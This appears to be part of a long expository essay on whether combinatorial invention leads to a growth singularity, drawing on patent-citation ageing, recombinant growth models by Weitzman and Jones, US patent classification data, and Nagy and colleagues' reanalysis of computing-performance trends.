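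Their raw figures suggest the opposite. The average age of a cited patent rose from 15.3 years in 1975 to 16.5 years in 1992. Counted in patents, it rose 29%, from about 838,000 to 1,082,000. If only newer patents made old ones obsolete, the age in patents should have stayed constant and the age in years should have fallen. Caballero and Jaffe's model can accommodate these increases because it lets the number of ideas per patent and the influence of each year's ideas vary over time. Another possible explanation is that computerised text search, introduced during this period, made old patents easier to find. A 30% better fit from such a flexible model is suggestive but not conclusive.

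*Fame and Obsolescence* (Higham, Governale and colleagues, 2016) measured how fast patents age by tracking citations to US patents granted in 1998, correcting for the changing number of applications. After the first two or three years, a patent's chance of a new citation fell exponentially, with a lifetime τ ranging from 5.1 years for computing and communications to 5.9 years for mechanical patents. At about 150,000 patents a year, roughly 800,000 newer patents are granted in that time, so the 500,000 in Solé and colleagues' example is at least the right order of magnitude. But the study covered patents from a single year, so it can't show whether lifetimes shorten when invention speeds up.

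In *Topology and Evolution of Technology Innovation Networks*, Valverde, Solé and colleagues measured age in blocks of 100,000 patents to avoid distortions from uneven growth in patenting. They did not test this unit against years.

The shape of the decline matters as much as how age is measured. In *Modeling innovation by a kinetic description of the patent citation system*, Csárdi, Strandburg and colleagues also counted age in patents, using more than 2 million patents and 16 million citations. They found that a patent is most attractive to cite after about 200,000 newer ones, which took 15 months in 1998–1999, and that its attractiveness then falls as a power law with an exponent of about 1.6. Because 1.6 is well above 1, the weights have a finite sum and there is no pole for any number of components, even though the decline is a power law.

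Csárdi and colleagues also tracked the total attractiveness of all patents, which corresponds roughly to R. It rose slowly after 1984 instead of levelling off. They attribute the rise to longer citation lists, which grew from 4.7 entries per patent in 1975 to 10.7 in 1999.

Scientific papers offer a similar test over a longer period. In *Attention decay in science*, Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues (2015) defined a paper's half-life by the last year in which it received at least half of its peak citations. Over the decades, this half-life shrank in years but stayed roughly constant when measured by the number of new papers published, as expected if newer work makes papers age. When they instead used the first year in which citations fell below half of the peak, the half-life was stable in years and grew when measured in new papers. *Unraveling the dynamics of growth, aging and inflation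 for citations* (2017) reports that papers age exponentially in years once the analysis removes the general rise in citations.

Patenting held steady at around 65,000 a year before 1983, which is a further argument against a model of pure pairwise combination in which technologies age only with calendar time. In that model, a constant rate of invention is an unstable equilibrium. With a lifetime of 5.5 years, a usable stock 1% above equilibrium would raise annual inventions by about half within 16 years and reach the singularity within 26, while a stock 1% below it would decline. Something outside the model must therefore have kept patenting steady.

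On balance, the evidence suggests that newer inventions cause at least part of the ageing. If that part is exponential or follows the steep power law that Csárdi and colleagues measured, it is enough to remove the pole. But this evidence comes from citations, which are an imperfect record of what inventors used. Patent examiners and attorneys add some of them, and many inventions are never patented.

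### What the model leaves out

Every invention ages in the same way in these equations, whether it is the screw or the floppy disk. If one invention in a hundred never aged, R would always be at least N/100, so it would have no ceiling and the pole would return. In the worked example, the pole would come around year 510, after more than two centuries of growth that was linear at first. Csárdi and colleagues found that inventors occasionally cite very old patents, including some that had gone almost uncited for long periods. A falling average citation rate therefore doesn't rule out a small core of inventions that never age.

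Solé and colleagues also leave the network of links between inventions implicit, and they acknowledge that they did not model the limited resources available for developing new technologies. Even in the linear phase of the example, the usable stock is equivalent to 500,000 fully current inventions, which form about 125 billion pairs. Inventors must turn the same share of those pairs into new inventions every year. If inventions age only with calendar time, the number of usable pairs goes to infinity, and the pole remains only if the capacity to try them grows just as fast.

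## What if there are more combinations than anyone can try?

Three hundred technologies form about 2 × 10^90 groups, and inventors will never examine more than a tiny fraction of them. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) builds an economic model around this problem. In the model, new ideas come from combining old ones, much as an agricultural research station breeds new plant varieties from existing ones. Weitzman concluded that potential ideas are abundant, and that growth ultimately depends on how many of them people can develop into usable form.

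### The cost of developing ideas

A simplified model shows how this removes the pole. Suppose it costs $3 million to develop an idea, each developed idea adds $1 million a year to output, and society spends 6% of output on development. With N ideas, output is N million dollars a year and development spending is 0.06N million, which pays for 0.02N new ideas. Growth is therefore exponential, at 2% a year. In general the rate is

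g = sv/c

where s is the share of output spent on development, v is the yearly output from one idea and c is the cost of developing one. The number of possible combinations doesn't appear in the formula.

The number of possible combinations limits growth only while ideas are scarce. In the earlier pairwise example, growth reaches 2% a year in year 50, halfway to the singularity. If society has the resources to expand the stock by at most 2% a year, growth stays at that rate from then on. By year 200 the stock is about 4,000, and the pairs would yield twenty times as many inventions a year as society can develop.

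In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), the economist Charles Jones observes that combinatorics has almost no formal role in Weitzman's growth rate, which he finds "somewhat disappointing and puzzling". Tsur and Zemel's *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (2006) exttends Weitzman's framework so that the economy chooses how much to spend on research. The growth rate still settles at a constant, though growth continues indefinitely only under certain conditions.

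Steady growth in the simplified model assumes that money earned from existing ideas funds the development of new ones, and that the cost and value of an idea stay constant. If the budget were fixed instead, society would develop the same number of ideas every year and growth would be linear. If the cost of developing an idea halved whenever the number of ideas, N, doubled, yearly additions would be proportional to N² and the pole would return.

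### How good is the best combination?

In the simplified model, all ideas are also equally valuable. In practice, people use the best design for a purpose and ignore most of the others, so a large number of mediocre combinations may be worth very little. Jones recalls the economist George Akerlof asking whether most combinations aren't "like chicken ice cream".

Suppose the value of each combination, or recipe, is an independent random draw from the same distribution. After K tries, the next recipe is as likely to be the best as any of the K before it, so it sets a new record with a probability of about 1/K. Jones compares this to the chance that today is the hottest day in K days of weather records, if the climate is stable and the days are independent.

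Let F̄(x) be the probability that a recipe's value exceeds x, and let Z be the best value so far. Jones proves that K × F̄(Z) settles into a random distribution with a mean of 1, for any continuous distribution of values. A typical best value therefore satisfies

F̄(Z) = 1/K

If values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, then F̄(x) = e^(−x), and solving the equation gives Z = ln K. For 300 ingredients, K is 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, so Z is about 208. The best recipe is only about 208 times as good as the average one. Adding another ingredient doubles the number of recipes but raises the best value by only ln 2, or about 0.69.

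A Pareto distribution has a much fatter tail, F̄(x) = x^(−β) for values above 1, which gives Z = K^(1/β). A smaller β means a fatter tail. With β = 2, the best of the same recipes has a value about 1.4 × 10^45 times the minimum. Every hundredfold increase in tries multiplies the best value by ten, whereas under the exponential distribution it adds 4.6.

The table gives typical best values for these and three other distributions. The last column shows how the best value grows if the number of ingredients grows exponentially and researchers evaluate every possible recipe.

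| Distribution of values | Unit | Best of 1,000 | Best of a million | Best of 2 × 10^90 | Growth of the best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | scale parameter | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.3 | linear |
| Normal | standard deviations above average | 3.1 | 4.8 | 20 | exponential, at half the rate of ingredients |
| Exponential | average | 6.9 | 13.8 | 208 | exponential, at the same rate as ingredients |
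| Lognormal | median | 22 | 116 | about 6 × 10^8 | double exponential |
| Pareto, β = 2 | minimum | 32 | 1,000 | 1.4 × 10^45 | double exponential |

Jones describes growth in the lognormal and Pareto cases as explosive, but neither has a pole. A finite number of tries always has a finite best value, however fat the distribution's tail, so the best value can have a singularity only if the number of tries has one.

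### Two routes to steady growth

Productivity in rich economies has grown at a fairly steady percentage rate for a long time, and economists want a model of invention that explains this. Jones describes an earlier model that Samuel Kortum published in 1997. In it, each researcher tries a fixed number of ideas per year and the number of researchers grows exponentially, so K does too. Productivity then grows exponentially only if the tail is Pareto. If K grows by 4% a year and β is 2, productivity grows by 2%. With an exponential tail, the same growth in K would make productivity grow only linearly.

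Jones reverses both assumptions. He gives recipe values a thin-tailed distribution, but sets K, the number of recipes evaluated, to 2^N, where N is the number of ingredients whose recipes researchers have evaluated. If the distribution is exponential, the value of the best recipe is proportional to ln K, and therefore to N. The logarithm exactly offsets the combinatorial growth in recipes, so productivity grows at the same rate as the number of ingredients.

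That rate comes from a separate equation:

dN/dt = bR^λN^φ

R is the number of researchers, b and λ are positive constants, and φ measures how much earlier work helps or hinders later work. Jones assumes that φ is below 1. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, then N eventually grows at rate λn/(1 − φ). For example, if λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, N eventually grows by 2% a year.

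Jones's model excludes a singularity through its assumption about φ, not through thin tails, which only make growth steady. If R is constant, the equation for N is the general growth equation from earlier, with a feedback exponent of z = φ − 1. Any φ above 1 would give N a pole, and productivity would have one too, even with an exponential tail.

Steady growth also requires the number of researchers to keep rising. If that number stopped growing, N would rise only as a power of time. With φ = 0 and an exponential tail, productivity would then grow linearly.

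### Can researchers evaluate that many recipes?

Jones's model seems to remove the limit that Weitzman identified. In it, researchers who go from 300 ingredients to 301 have to learn the value of another 2 × 10^90 recipes. A million researchers who each tested a thousand recipes a year for a century would test only 10^11. If recipe values follow an exponential distribution, the best of those would be about 25 times the average, compared with 208 times for the full set.

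Jones acknowledges the problem and argues that people can discard bad combinations without spending time on them. Chess grandmasters often find the best move without examining most lines of play. He also calculates that, with λ = 1 and φ = 0, the number of recipes that improve on the best so far grows only in proportion to the number of researchers, so each researcher would have a constant number of improvements to work on.

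This reply is only partly convincing. A grandmaster can ignore most moves because chess positions have patterns, so experience with one position helps in another. But if the values of recipes are independent draws, a researcher learns nothing about one recipe by testing another, and the only way to find the best one is to test them all.

Real recipes that share ingredients probably have related values. Jones leaves this case to future research, though he expects his result to hold if the correlation fades quickly. Strong correlation can make search much easier. In the extreme case, a recipe's value is the sum of separate contributions from its ingredients, and researchers only need to test 300 ingredients and keep the helpful ones. If a typical new ingredient is as likely to help as the earlier ones were, the best value still rises roughly in proportion to N. Jones's growth law could therefore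 hold without 2^N tests, but for a different reason from the one in his model.

### Evidence on the tail

Nobody can sample the values of all possible technologies, so the evidence on the tail is indirect, and Jones starts with the number of improvements. After K tries, a new one beats the best so far with a probability of about 1/K, so the number of record-breaking ideas per year is (dK/dt)/K, the growth rate of K. This number is constant in Kortum's model, while in Jones's it is proportional to dN/dt, which grows exponentially.

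Kortum had good reason to prefer a constant. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. By 2019 that number had risen to 186,000, and the US patent office granted 390,000 in total. Jones estimates that in Kortum's model, the increase in patents would imply an eightfold rise in economic growth, which didn't happen.

Changes in patent law may explain some of the increase, so Jones also looks at "breakthrough" patents, which Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) identified as those whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. The annual number rose more than twentyfold over the century, but it plunged during the Second World War, was relatively stable from 1950 to 1980, and then rose about eightfold by 2002. Excluding computers and electronics, it still grew by an average of 2% a year after 1950. Academic publications grew by 3.3–4.4%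 a year from 1970, depending on the database.

These counts favour Jones's assumption that K grows faster than exponentially. They don't measure the tail directly, because the chance of a record is 1/K for every distribution. To learn about the tail, we also need the fact that productivity growth stayed roughly steady. If improvements become far more frequent but growth doesn't speed up, each improvement must be proportionally smaller. A thin tail would produce this pattern, but so would inventors starting to patent more trivial ideas.

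Differences between firms are evidence against thin tails. With an exponential tail, the best recipe beats the runner-up by an average of one unit, where a unit is the value of an average recipe. When the best is worth 208 units, that is a lead of about 0.5%. With a Pareto tail and β = 2, the typical lead is about 41%, however many recipes researchers have tried. If tails are thin, leading firms' advantages over their rivals should therefore shrink towards zero, along with the profit margins that depend on them. Jones accepts that this doesn't match the facts and calls for a new theory of what keeps firms different. Until there is one, the case for thin tails is plausible but incomplete.

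### AI as a searcher of combinations

If the limit is how much people can search, AI could raise it. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019) model this in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*. One of their examples is Atomwise, a company whose software predicts which of a vast number of chemical compounds are worth investigating as drugs.

In their model, the world has A ideas, and each researcher can draw on A^φ of them, where φ is between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5, a researcher can draw on 100 ideas out of 10,000, but only 1,000 out of a million. These form 2^(A^φ) combinations, and each researcher's discoveries are proportional to

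(2^(θA^φ) − 1)/θ

The parameter θ describes how well researchers can search the combinations, and small changes in it greatly change the result. With 100 accessible ideas, the expression is about 10,000 at θ = 0.1 and 5.2 million at θ = 0.2. As θ approaches zero, the expression approaches A^φ × ln 2, which is 69.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that growing complexity eventually overwhelms any search technology, so that θ falls to zero as A grows. Their model then has the same long-run growth rate as Jones's, λn/(1 − φ), where n is now population growth. An AI that is better at finding good combinations raises θ, which speeds up growth only temporarily. The growth rate rises permanently if AI gives researchers access to more existing knowledge, because that raises φ. With λ = 1 and population growth of 1%, an increase in φ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises long-run growth from 2% to 2.5%.

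Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ declines, and say this appeals to them partly because it avoids unbounded growth. They show that if θ stays above zero, however small, the growth rate eventually rises without limit. The equation then also has a pole, because the wait for each new idea shrinks in proportion to 2^(−θA^φ), and these waits have a finite sum for any positive θ and φ.

The pole can remain even if θ falls to zero. It depends on θA^φ, which is roughly the number of ideas whose combinations the technology can search completely. If φ = 0.5 and θ = A^(−0.25), θ falls to zero as A grows, but θA^φ rises from 10 when there are 10,000 ideas to 100 when there are 100 million, and the pole remains. To get the long-run growth rate that Agrawal and colleagues derive, θ has to fall faster than A^(−φ), which means the technology has to lose search power faster than the researchers' accessible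 knowledge grows. Agrawal and colleagues give no evidence on whether it would.

### What AI might lead firms to search for

A better search tool also changes which combinations are worth pursuing. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), firms choose how far apart the ideas they combine are. Distant combinations succeed less often but add more to knowledge, and a successful firm has a monopoly until the next innovation displaces it. AI makes all combinations easier, especially distant ones, but it also helps competitors, so monopolies end sooner. A distant combination shortens its inventor's monopoly further because it opens up more opportunities for rivals.

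In the main simulation, firms combine increasingly distant ideas until AI performs about 80% of research tasks, then shift back towards closer ones. Growth keeps rising because discoveries become more frequent. In a second simulation, where distant innovations create more opportunities for rivals, distance peaks at 25% automation, while growth rises until automation reaches about 70% and then falls.

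Neither simulation can produce a pole. Bazzichi and colleagues assume that humans always do some of the research tasks and, in the main model, that the price of AI rises in step with the stock of knowledge. AI therefore never gets cheaper relative to wages, and growth is steady at every level of automation. The model is more useful as a warning that faster search needn't mean more radical invention.

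Some evidence also complicates the assumption that distant combinations matter most. In *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) studied 41 million papers published between 1965 and 2024 and found that those combining more distant knowledge tended to be less disruptive, meaning that later researchers were less likely to cite them in place of the work they built on. The pattern held across fields, periods and team sizes. But a paper can be valuable without being disruptive. The 2001 draft of the human genome ranks in the bottom 13% for disruption, though most people would consider it a major contribution.

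### Does faster search remove the limit?

Testing faster makes little difference. A machine that had tested 10^18 recipes every second since the Big Bang would by now have tried every combination of about 118 ingredients. Doubling its speed would add one ingredient. If inventors had 300 ingredients and added 2% a year, the total number of tests would have to grow 64-fold in the first year to keep up, and by a larger factor each year after.

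Good predictions help much more because they let researchers skip most of the tests, but they don't turn an idea into a usable product. In the simplified model at the start of this section, suppose search accounts for $1 million of the $3 million it costs to develop an idea. If AI made search free, growth would rise from 2% to 3% a year and stay there. If AI halved the whole cost, growth would rise to 4%. In the pairwise example, the budget would then start to limit growth in year 75 instead of year 50.

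Improvements of this kind move the limit but don't remove it. A pole requires the cost per idea to keep falling towards zero fast enough as ideas accumulate. In the simplified model, dividing c by any fixed positive power of N would be enough. That is hard to imagine for drugs, which need trials in people, or for aircraft, which somebody has to build and fly. It is easier to imagine for inventions that a computer can both propose and test, such as the logic circuits in Arthur and Polak's experiment. Even there, each test uses computing time, so the number of circuits anyone can try depends on how fast computing improves.

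## What do patent records show?

Patents are the closest thing to a public record of which technologies inventors have combined. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) give each patent they grant one or more technology codes that describe what is new about the invention. In code 505/160, for example, 505 is the class for superconductor technology, and 160 is the subclass for measuring and testing devices that use superconductors above 30 kelvin. By treating each code as a technology, researchers can count technologies and find out which ones inventors have combined and when each combination first appeared.

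A patent's codes cover only what is new in the invention, so they don't list all its parts. Patents also don't correspond neatly to products. Nobody can patent an aeroplane as a whole, and the Wright brothers' 1906 patent for a "flying machine" covers a method of controlling one.

### Few new codes, many new combinations

*Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) uses these codes to study US patents from 1790 to 2010. *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system* (Lafond and Kim, 2017) reports that patent numbers had passed 7.8 million by October 2010.

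Youn and colleagues kept running totals of patents, distinct codes and distinct combinations. A combination is the exact set of codes on a patent, even if that set has only one code. For example, five patents with the codes A, AB, AB, CDE and E have five distinct codes and four distinct combinations, because AB appears twice.

Seventy-seven percent of patents carry at least two technology codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12%.

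Until about 1870, all three totals grew exponentially and roughly in step. After that, new codes became much rarer. There were about 150,000 codes by the late nineteenth century and only about 160,000 in the latest data. Combinations, however, kept pace with patents for the whole period, at about 0.6 per patent, so about six patents in ten introduced a new combination and the rest reused an old one. This ratio comes from cumulative totals, and more than half of all patents date from after 1980, so it could hide changes in earlier decades.

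There is no sign that the share of patents with new combinations has fallen, as it should have if inventors were running out of them. The 160,000 codes can form about 12.9 billion pairs, but patents had used fewer than 5 million combinations of any size. This fits Weitzman's view that potential ideas are abundant.

The patent record doesn't fit a model in which inventors turn a constant share of all pairs of codes into patents every year. Going from 150,000 codes to 160,000 raises the number of pairs by only about 14%, but yearly patents rose more than tenfold. Most of that growth must have come from something other than the number of codes, such as more inventors or more codes per patent.

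Some new combinations are also more novel than others. Youn and colleagues call a combination "narrow" if all its codes belong to one class. About half of multi-code patents were narrow before 1930 and about 30% in the decades after the Second World War, and the share was back to about half by 2010. The recent rise coincided with the boom in patenting, so some of the boom may consist of variations on existing ideas. But the number of classes is a poor guide to importance. The patent on recombinant DNA, an undisputed breakthrough, combines 24 codes, 20 of them from the same class. Youn and colleagues say their study does not assess the quality of inventions.

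### Has the patent count followed a hyperbola?

A count heading for a pole should double faster and faster. IPWatchdog's *Eleven Million Patents* (2021) gives dates for three milestones: 100,000 US patents by early 1870, one million in 1911 and 11 million in May 2021. Crouch (2025), in *The Surprising Headline of 2025*, reports that the USPTO has issued roughly 325,000 utility patents a year since 2021, which brings the total to about 12.5 million at the end of 2025. (Utility patents cover how things work. Design patents, which cover how they look, have their own numbering.)

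| Period | Patents at start | Patents at end | Average growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1911 | 100,000 | 1 million | 5.6% | 12 years |
| 1911–2010 | 1 million | 7.8 million | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 2010–2021 | 7.8 million | 11 million | 3.2% | 21 years |
| 2021–2025 | 11 million | about 12.5 million | 2.8% | 25 years |

The doubling time got longer, then shorter, then longer again. A pairwise hyperbola through the first two milestones would have reached infinity around 1916. One through the 1911 and 2021 milestones reaches infinity around 2032, but it gives too few patents in 2010 (5.6 million) and far too many at the end of 2025 (about 19 million). Someone looking only at 1911 to 2021 would still have found superexponential growth, because the doubling time shrank during that period.

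The yearly number has since stopped rising. PatentWorld's *Patent Count* gives 70,941 US grants of all types in 1976 and a peak of about 392,600 in 2019. StatNano's *Total patents in USPTO (Patent)* gives 378,766 for 2025. The patent data company IFI CLAIMS (2026) reports that US applications fell by 9% in 2025.

Patent applications are still growing worldwide. *Patents highlights*, from the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), reports just under 2 million in 2010 and 3.7 million in 2024, an average increase of about 4.7% a year. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Indicators 2025* (2025) puts growth in 2024 at 4.9%, close to that average, as one would expect from exponential growth. China's patent office received about 150,000 of the roughly 170,000 additional applications in 2024, so the global trend depends heavily on filings there.

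All of these figures partly measure what patent offices do. The early growth includes patents granted from 1793 to 1836, when the US government didn't examine them for novelty. Grants can also rise without a matching rise in invention. In the USPTO's *Table of Annual U.S. Patent Activity Since 1790*, utility grants rise by 44% between 1964 and 1966, from 47,375 to 68,405, while applications rise by only 1%.

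The patent count overstates growth in invention if firms start to patent more trivial inventions, and understates it if the patent office has too few examiners or inventors keep more of their work secret. Invention could therefore be accelerating despite the present plateau in patents, but the patent count isn't evidence that it is.

### Exponential growth without a pole

Bellina and colleagues offer a combinatorial explanation for why patents have no pole. They describe rapid growth in US patents from 1800 until about 1860 and exponential growth from then until 2020, the end of their data. They fit an exponential to the data from 1900. They also find that the number of codes grew roughly linearly until 1980, and that patents grow exponentially with the number of codes.

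Their model starts from the TAP equation with combinations of every size, but it uses codes as the components and patents as the products:

dP/dC = e^(βC)

P is the number of patents and C is the number of codes. The fitted β is 4.18 × 10^−5, so the number of patents doubles with about every 16,600 new codes. When C is small, each new code comes with about one patent. At 160,586 codes, each new code comes with about 821 patents.

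Time doesn't appear in this equation. To bring it in, multiply both sides by the number of new codes per year:

dP/dt = e^(βC) × dC/dt

If codes arrive at a steady pace, C rises linearly and P rises exponentially. If C went to infinity at a finite date, P would too. The model has no pole because it lacks the feedback in the TAP equation, where new items become components of further items. In this model, the patents that codes lead to never produce new codes. Bellina and colleagues observe the steady arrival of codes in the data, but the model doesn't explain it.

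That is a strange thing to leave out, since examiners create new codes when the existing ones can't describe an invention. Suppose inventors produce νe^(βC) patents a year and one patent in every q leads to a new code. Then

dC/dt = (ν/q)e^(βC)

This is the equation behind the milestone curve discussed earlier, and it has a pole. But if the chance that a patent leads to a new code falls as e^(−βC), the two exponentials cancel, ν new codes arrive every year, and patents grow exponentially. The fit by Bellina and colleagues implies such a fall, from about one code per patent to one per 821. So the feedback may exist but weaken as codes accumulate. It would have to weaken fast enough to remove the pole. If the chance fell only as e^(−0.9βC), dC/dt would be νe^(0.1βC), which still has a pole.

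Under the fitted relation, the rise from one million patents in 1911 to 11 million in 2021 should have come with about 57,000 new codes. But Youn and colleagues' figure of 150,000 codes by the late nineteenth century leaves room for only about 11,000. Both studies used the USPTO's codes, but their descriptions are hard to reconcile.

The most recent years are uninformative for another reason. Youn and colleagues counted about 160,590 codes in records from January 2014, and Bellina and colleagues give 160,586 for 2020. The USPTO went on granting more than 300,000 patents a year, although the model, read literally, implies that patenting should have stopped when new codes did. New codes probably stopped because the office replaced this classification with the Cooperative Patent Classification, a change that Lafond and Kim report.

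### Codes in hindsight

Both studies also depend on a classification that the patent office keeps revising. When the office creates a code, it relabels older patents that fit. For example, it created the nanotechnology class in 2004, but the earliest patent in it is from 1975, so nanotechnology first appears in 1975 in a series based on current codes. Of the patents from 1976, 40% are now in a different main class from their original one.

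Applying current patent classes to old patents can make it look as if few new technologies are appearing. When Lafond and Kim did this, most classes appeared in the nineteenth century and few after that, much like the slowdown that Youn and colleagues found. When Lafond and Kim instead used archives to count the classes that existed at the time, the number grew roughly linearly, by about 2.4 classes a year. They reproduced both patterns with a simple model in which classes grow and sometimes split.

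Their study makes the slowdown in codes much less certain, along with any growth law fitted to the same codes. It doesn't prove that the slowdown is an illusion, because it covers fewer than 500 main classes. Historical data on subclasses is hard to collect.

The archival count would also allow a stronger feedback. The number of classes in that count grows roughly as P^0.378, so ten times as many patents come with about 2.4 times as many classes. If inventors turned a constant share of all groups of k classes into patents every year, yearly patents would be proportional to P^(0.378k). The exponent is 0.76 for pairs, which gives no pole, but 1.13 for groups of three, which does. The weak point is the assumption of a constant share, because Youn and colleagues found that the gap between possible and used combinations kept widening.

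### Missing feedback or ageing?

Bellina and colleagues present their model as an alternative to ageing, which they say earlier work needed to slow hyperbolic growth to exponential growth. But the ageing model of Solé and colleagues gives lasting exponential growth only if the ageing rate and the number of components happen to match exactly. Bellina and colleagues' model therefore explains a century of exponential growth more easily, while the recent plateau in yearly grants looks more like the linear growth that exponential ageing produces. Neither point is strong evidence, because the plateau could equally reflect patent office budgets.

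Evidence on whether old technologies drop out of use is more relevant. Youn and colleagues found that patents filed since 2000 had used 89% of all codes, and that 99% of codes never went unused for more than seven years. They contrast this with citations, which do decline as patents age. Both findings can be true, because inventors may stop building on a particular valve from 1890 while valves in general remain just as useful. The list of codes also favours surviving technologies, since the patent office abolishes and merges categories as it revises the system.

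To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need each year's full set of codes, down to the subclass, and the codes that examiners originally gave each patent. They could then compare fields. If Bellina and colleagues are right, patenting in a field should speed up after the office adds new codes for it, regardless of how quickly inventors stop using old patents. If ageing is the explanation, patenting should follow the stock of recent patents in the field, whether or not the office adds codes. Researchers would also need to check whether the new codes came before the speed-up, because examiners may add codes when a field is already busy.

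### Which pairs do inventors combine?

The gap between possible and used combinations is widening, and chance doesn't explain well which ones inventors choose. Youn and colleagues roughly estimate that inventors who picked combinations at random from 10,000 codes would repeat one about once in 10,000 tries, whereas real inventors do so 40% of the time.

Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, tried to predict new pairs of technology codes. They used 1.3 million European patents and 7,200 fairly broad codes from the International Patent Classification. They added each code to the vocabulary of BERT, a small language model, and trained the model on patent titles and abstracts together with their codes. The model represents a code in each patent as a list of numbers that reflects the surrounding language. Two codes count as similar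 if, among all pairs of their representations, the closest 1% are similar on average.

For the period 2011–2015, about 20 million pairs of codes had never appeared on the same patent. Fenoaltea and colleagues counted as real innovations only the about 1,000 pairs that then occurred together far more often than chance would predict. They chose this strict threshold to exclude flukes, so the true number of first pairings is larger.

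In a test on 2024 patents it had not seen in training, the model ranked a pair that became an innovation above one that didn't about 94% of the time. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 with about 25 times as many parameters reached at most 86%. Pairs that first appeared together in 2023 were already more similar in 2006 than random pairs were. Inventors in the two fields had been describing their work in increasingly similar language long before anyone combined the fields.

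Because innovations are so rare, a method with 94% accuracy can rule out most pairs but can't narrow the candidates to a short list. On average, 6% of the other pairs rank above a successful one, which is about 1.2 million of the 20 million candidates. The method also predicts which combinations inventors will make, rather than which would work, so a brilliant combination that nobody thinks of counts as a non-event.

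Even so, the result contradicts the pairwise model's assumption that all pairs are equally likely to produce something. Inventors mostly combine technologies that are close together, and this could change the growth law. Suppose each technology has about ten neighbours close enough to combine with. Then N technologies offer about 5N promising pairs instead of N²/2, and if inventors realise a constant share of them each year, growth is exponential. If the number of neighbours grows with any positive power of N, the singularity returns. Fenoaltea and colleagues worked with a fixed list of codes, so they couldn't test whether technologies gain neighbours as the total number grows.

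## Has computing performance grown faster than exponentially?

The claim that computing is heading for a singularity is about how well machines perform, which patent counts don't measure. Most of the evidence comes from a database that the engineers Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published in 2006. They concluded that information technology had improved exponentially for over a century. In a 2011 paper, Nagy and colleagues reanalysed the data and rejected exponential growth in every series. They found faster growth, but couldn't tell whether it leads to a singularity.

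### Six measures of progress

Transistors per chip can't measure a mechanical calculator, so Koh and Magee looked for measures that apply across technologies. They picked three tasks: storing information, transporting it and transforming it by calculation. For each task, they divided the output by a resource it required, such as space, time or money.

| Task | Physical measure | Cost measure | Technologies |
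|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | megabits per cubic centimetre | megabits per dollar | punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
| Transport | kilobits per second | kilobits per second, per kilometre and dollar | single, coaxial and optical cables |
| Calculation | millions of instructions per second (MIPS) | MIPS per dollar | mechanical calculators, then computers made from vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits |

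The dollars are 2004 dollars, adjusted for inflation. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century.

In *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Koh and Magee (2008) estimate that information technology improved by 19–37% a year, doubling in performance every two to four years. Energy technologies such as batteries and engines improved by only 3–13% a year. Koh and Magee suggest that information devices are more modular, so engineers can improve one part without redesigning the rest.

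Both teams kept only record-setting machines, so they didn't have to track every machine ever built, which would be hopeless for the nineteenth century. But a series of records can't show a decline, so if prices rise for three years and then recover, the series just has a gap for that period.

### Shrinking doubling times

Nagy and colleagues fitted the curve

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where y is performance, α and β set its level and pace, and λ sets how much the curve bends. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary exponential e^(α + βt). Differentiating gives

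dy/dt = β(1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ − 1) = βy^(1−λ)

This is the general growth equation from earlier, with μ = β and feedback exponent z = −λ. A negative λ therefore produces a pole at t = −(α + 1/λ)/β.

The percentage growth rate is βy^(−λ), so the doubling time at any moment is

0.693 × (1 + λ(α + βt))/β

This is a straight line with a slope of 0.693λ. The doubling time falls by the same amount every year, and the singularity comes when it reaches zero. For example, if performance currently doubles every three years and the doubling time shrinks by 0.05 years (about 18 days) a year, the singularity is 60 years away and z is about 0.07.

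Computing performance doesn't follow the pairwise model's equation. That equation has a feedback exponent of z = 1, so the doubling time would shrink by 0.69 years every year, and a technology whose performance initially doubled every three years would reach infinite performance in just over four years. The exponent for performance must be far smaller than 1. This doesn't refute the pairwise model of invention, because that model describes the number of technologies, not their performance.

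Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of performance and treated each machine's distance from the line as an independent accident. But an exceptional machine usually has close relatives a few years later, so several points in a row can lie above the trend and look like a bend. Nagy and colleagues therefore let the errors at dates t and t′ have a covariance of

σ² exp(−|t − t′|/ρ)

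Here σ² is the variance of the errors, and ρ sets how long a deviation from the trend lasts. If ρ were ten years, errors five years apart would have a correlation of 0.61, and errors 30 years apart a correlation of 0.05. A run of good machines is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent points.

Even with this correction, λ was significantly below zero in all six series. Nagy and colleagues estimated doubling times for 1900, 1950 and 2000, and a singularity year for each series, but judged the uncertainties "much too large to enable any meaningful timing". A series can curve significantly and still leave the singularity year very uncertain, because the year depends heavily on the slope. With a doubling time of three years, a slope of 0.05 puts the singularity 60 years away, but 0.03 puts it 100 years away and 0.1 only 30.

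### A theory behind the curve

An appendix to the paper derives the same curve from assumptions about when inventions arrive. Suppose an innovation has many requirements, and it arrives when engineers complete the last one. If the completion times are sufficiently independent, the probability F(t) that the innovation has arrived by time t is approximately

F(t) = exp(−(1 + λ(α + βt))^(−1/λ))

Nagy and colleagues also assume that unit cost falls as F rises, and that the costs of independent technologies add up. The probability that two independent technologies have both arrived is the product of their separate probabilities. Only a logarithm turns products into sums, so the cost must be proportional to −log F. Performance is one divided by cost, which gives the fitted curve.

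When λ is negative, this distribution has a latest possible date. By then the innovation is certain to have arrived, so F is 1, the cost is zero and performance is infinite. The singularity in this derivation comes from that latest date, which follows from the assumptions without requiring technologies to multiply by combining. A hyperbola can therefore fit performance data well without supporting the combinatorial models.

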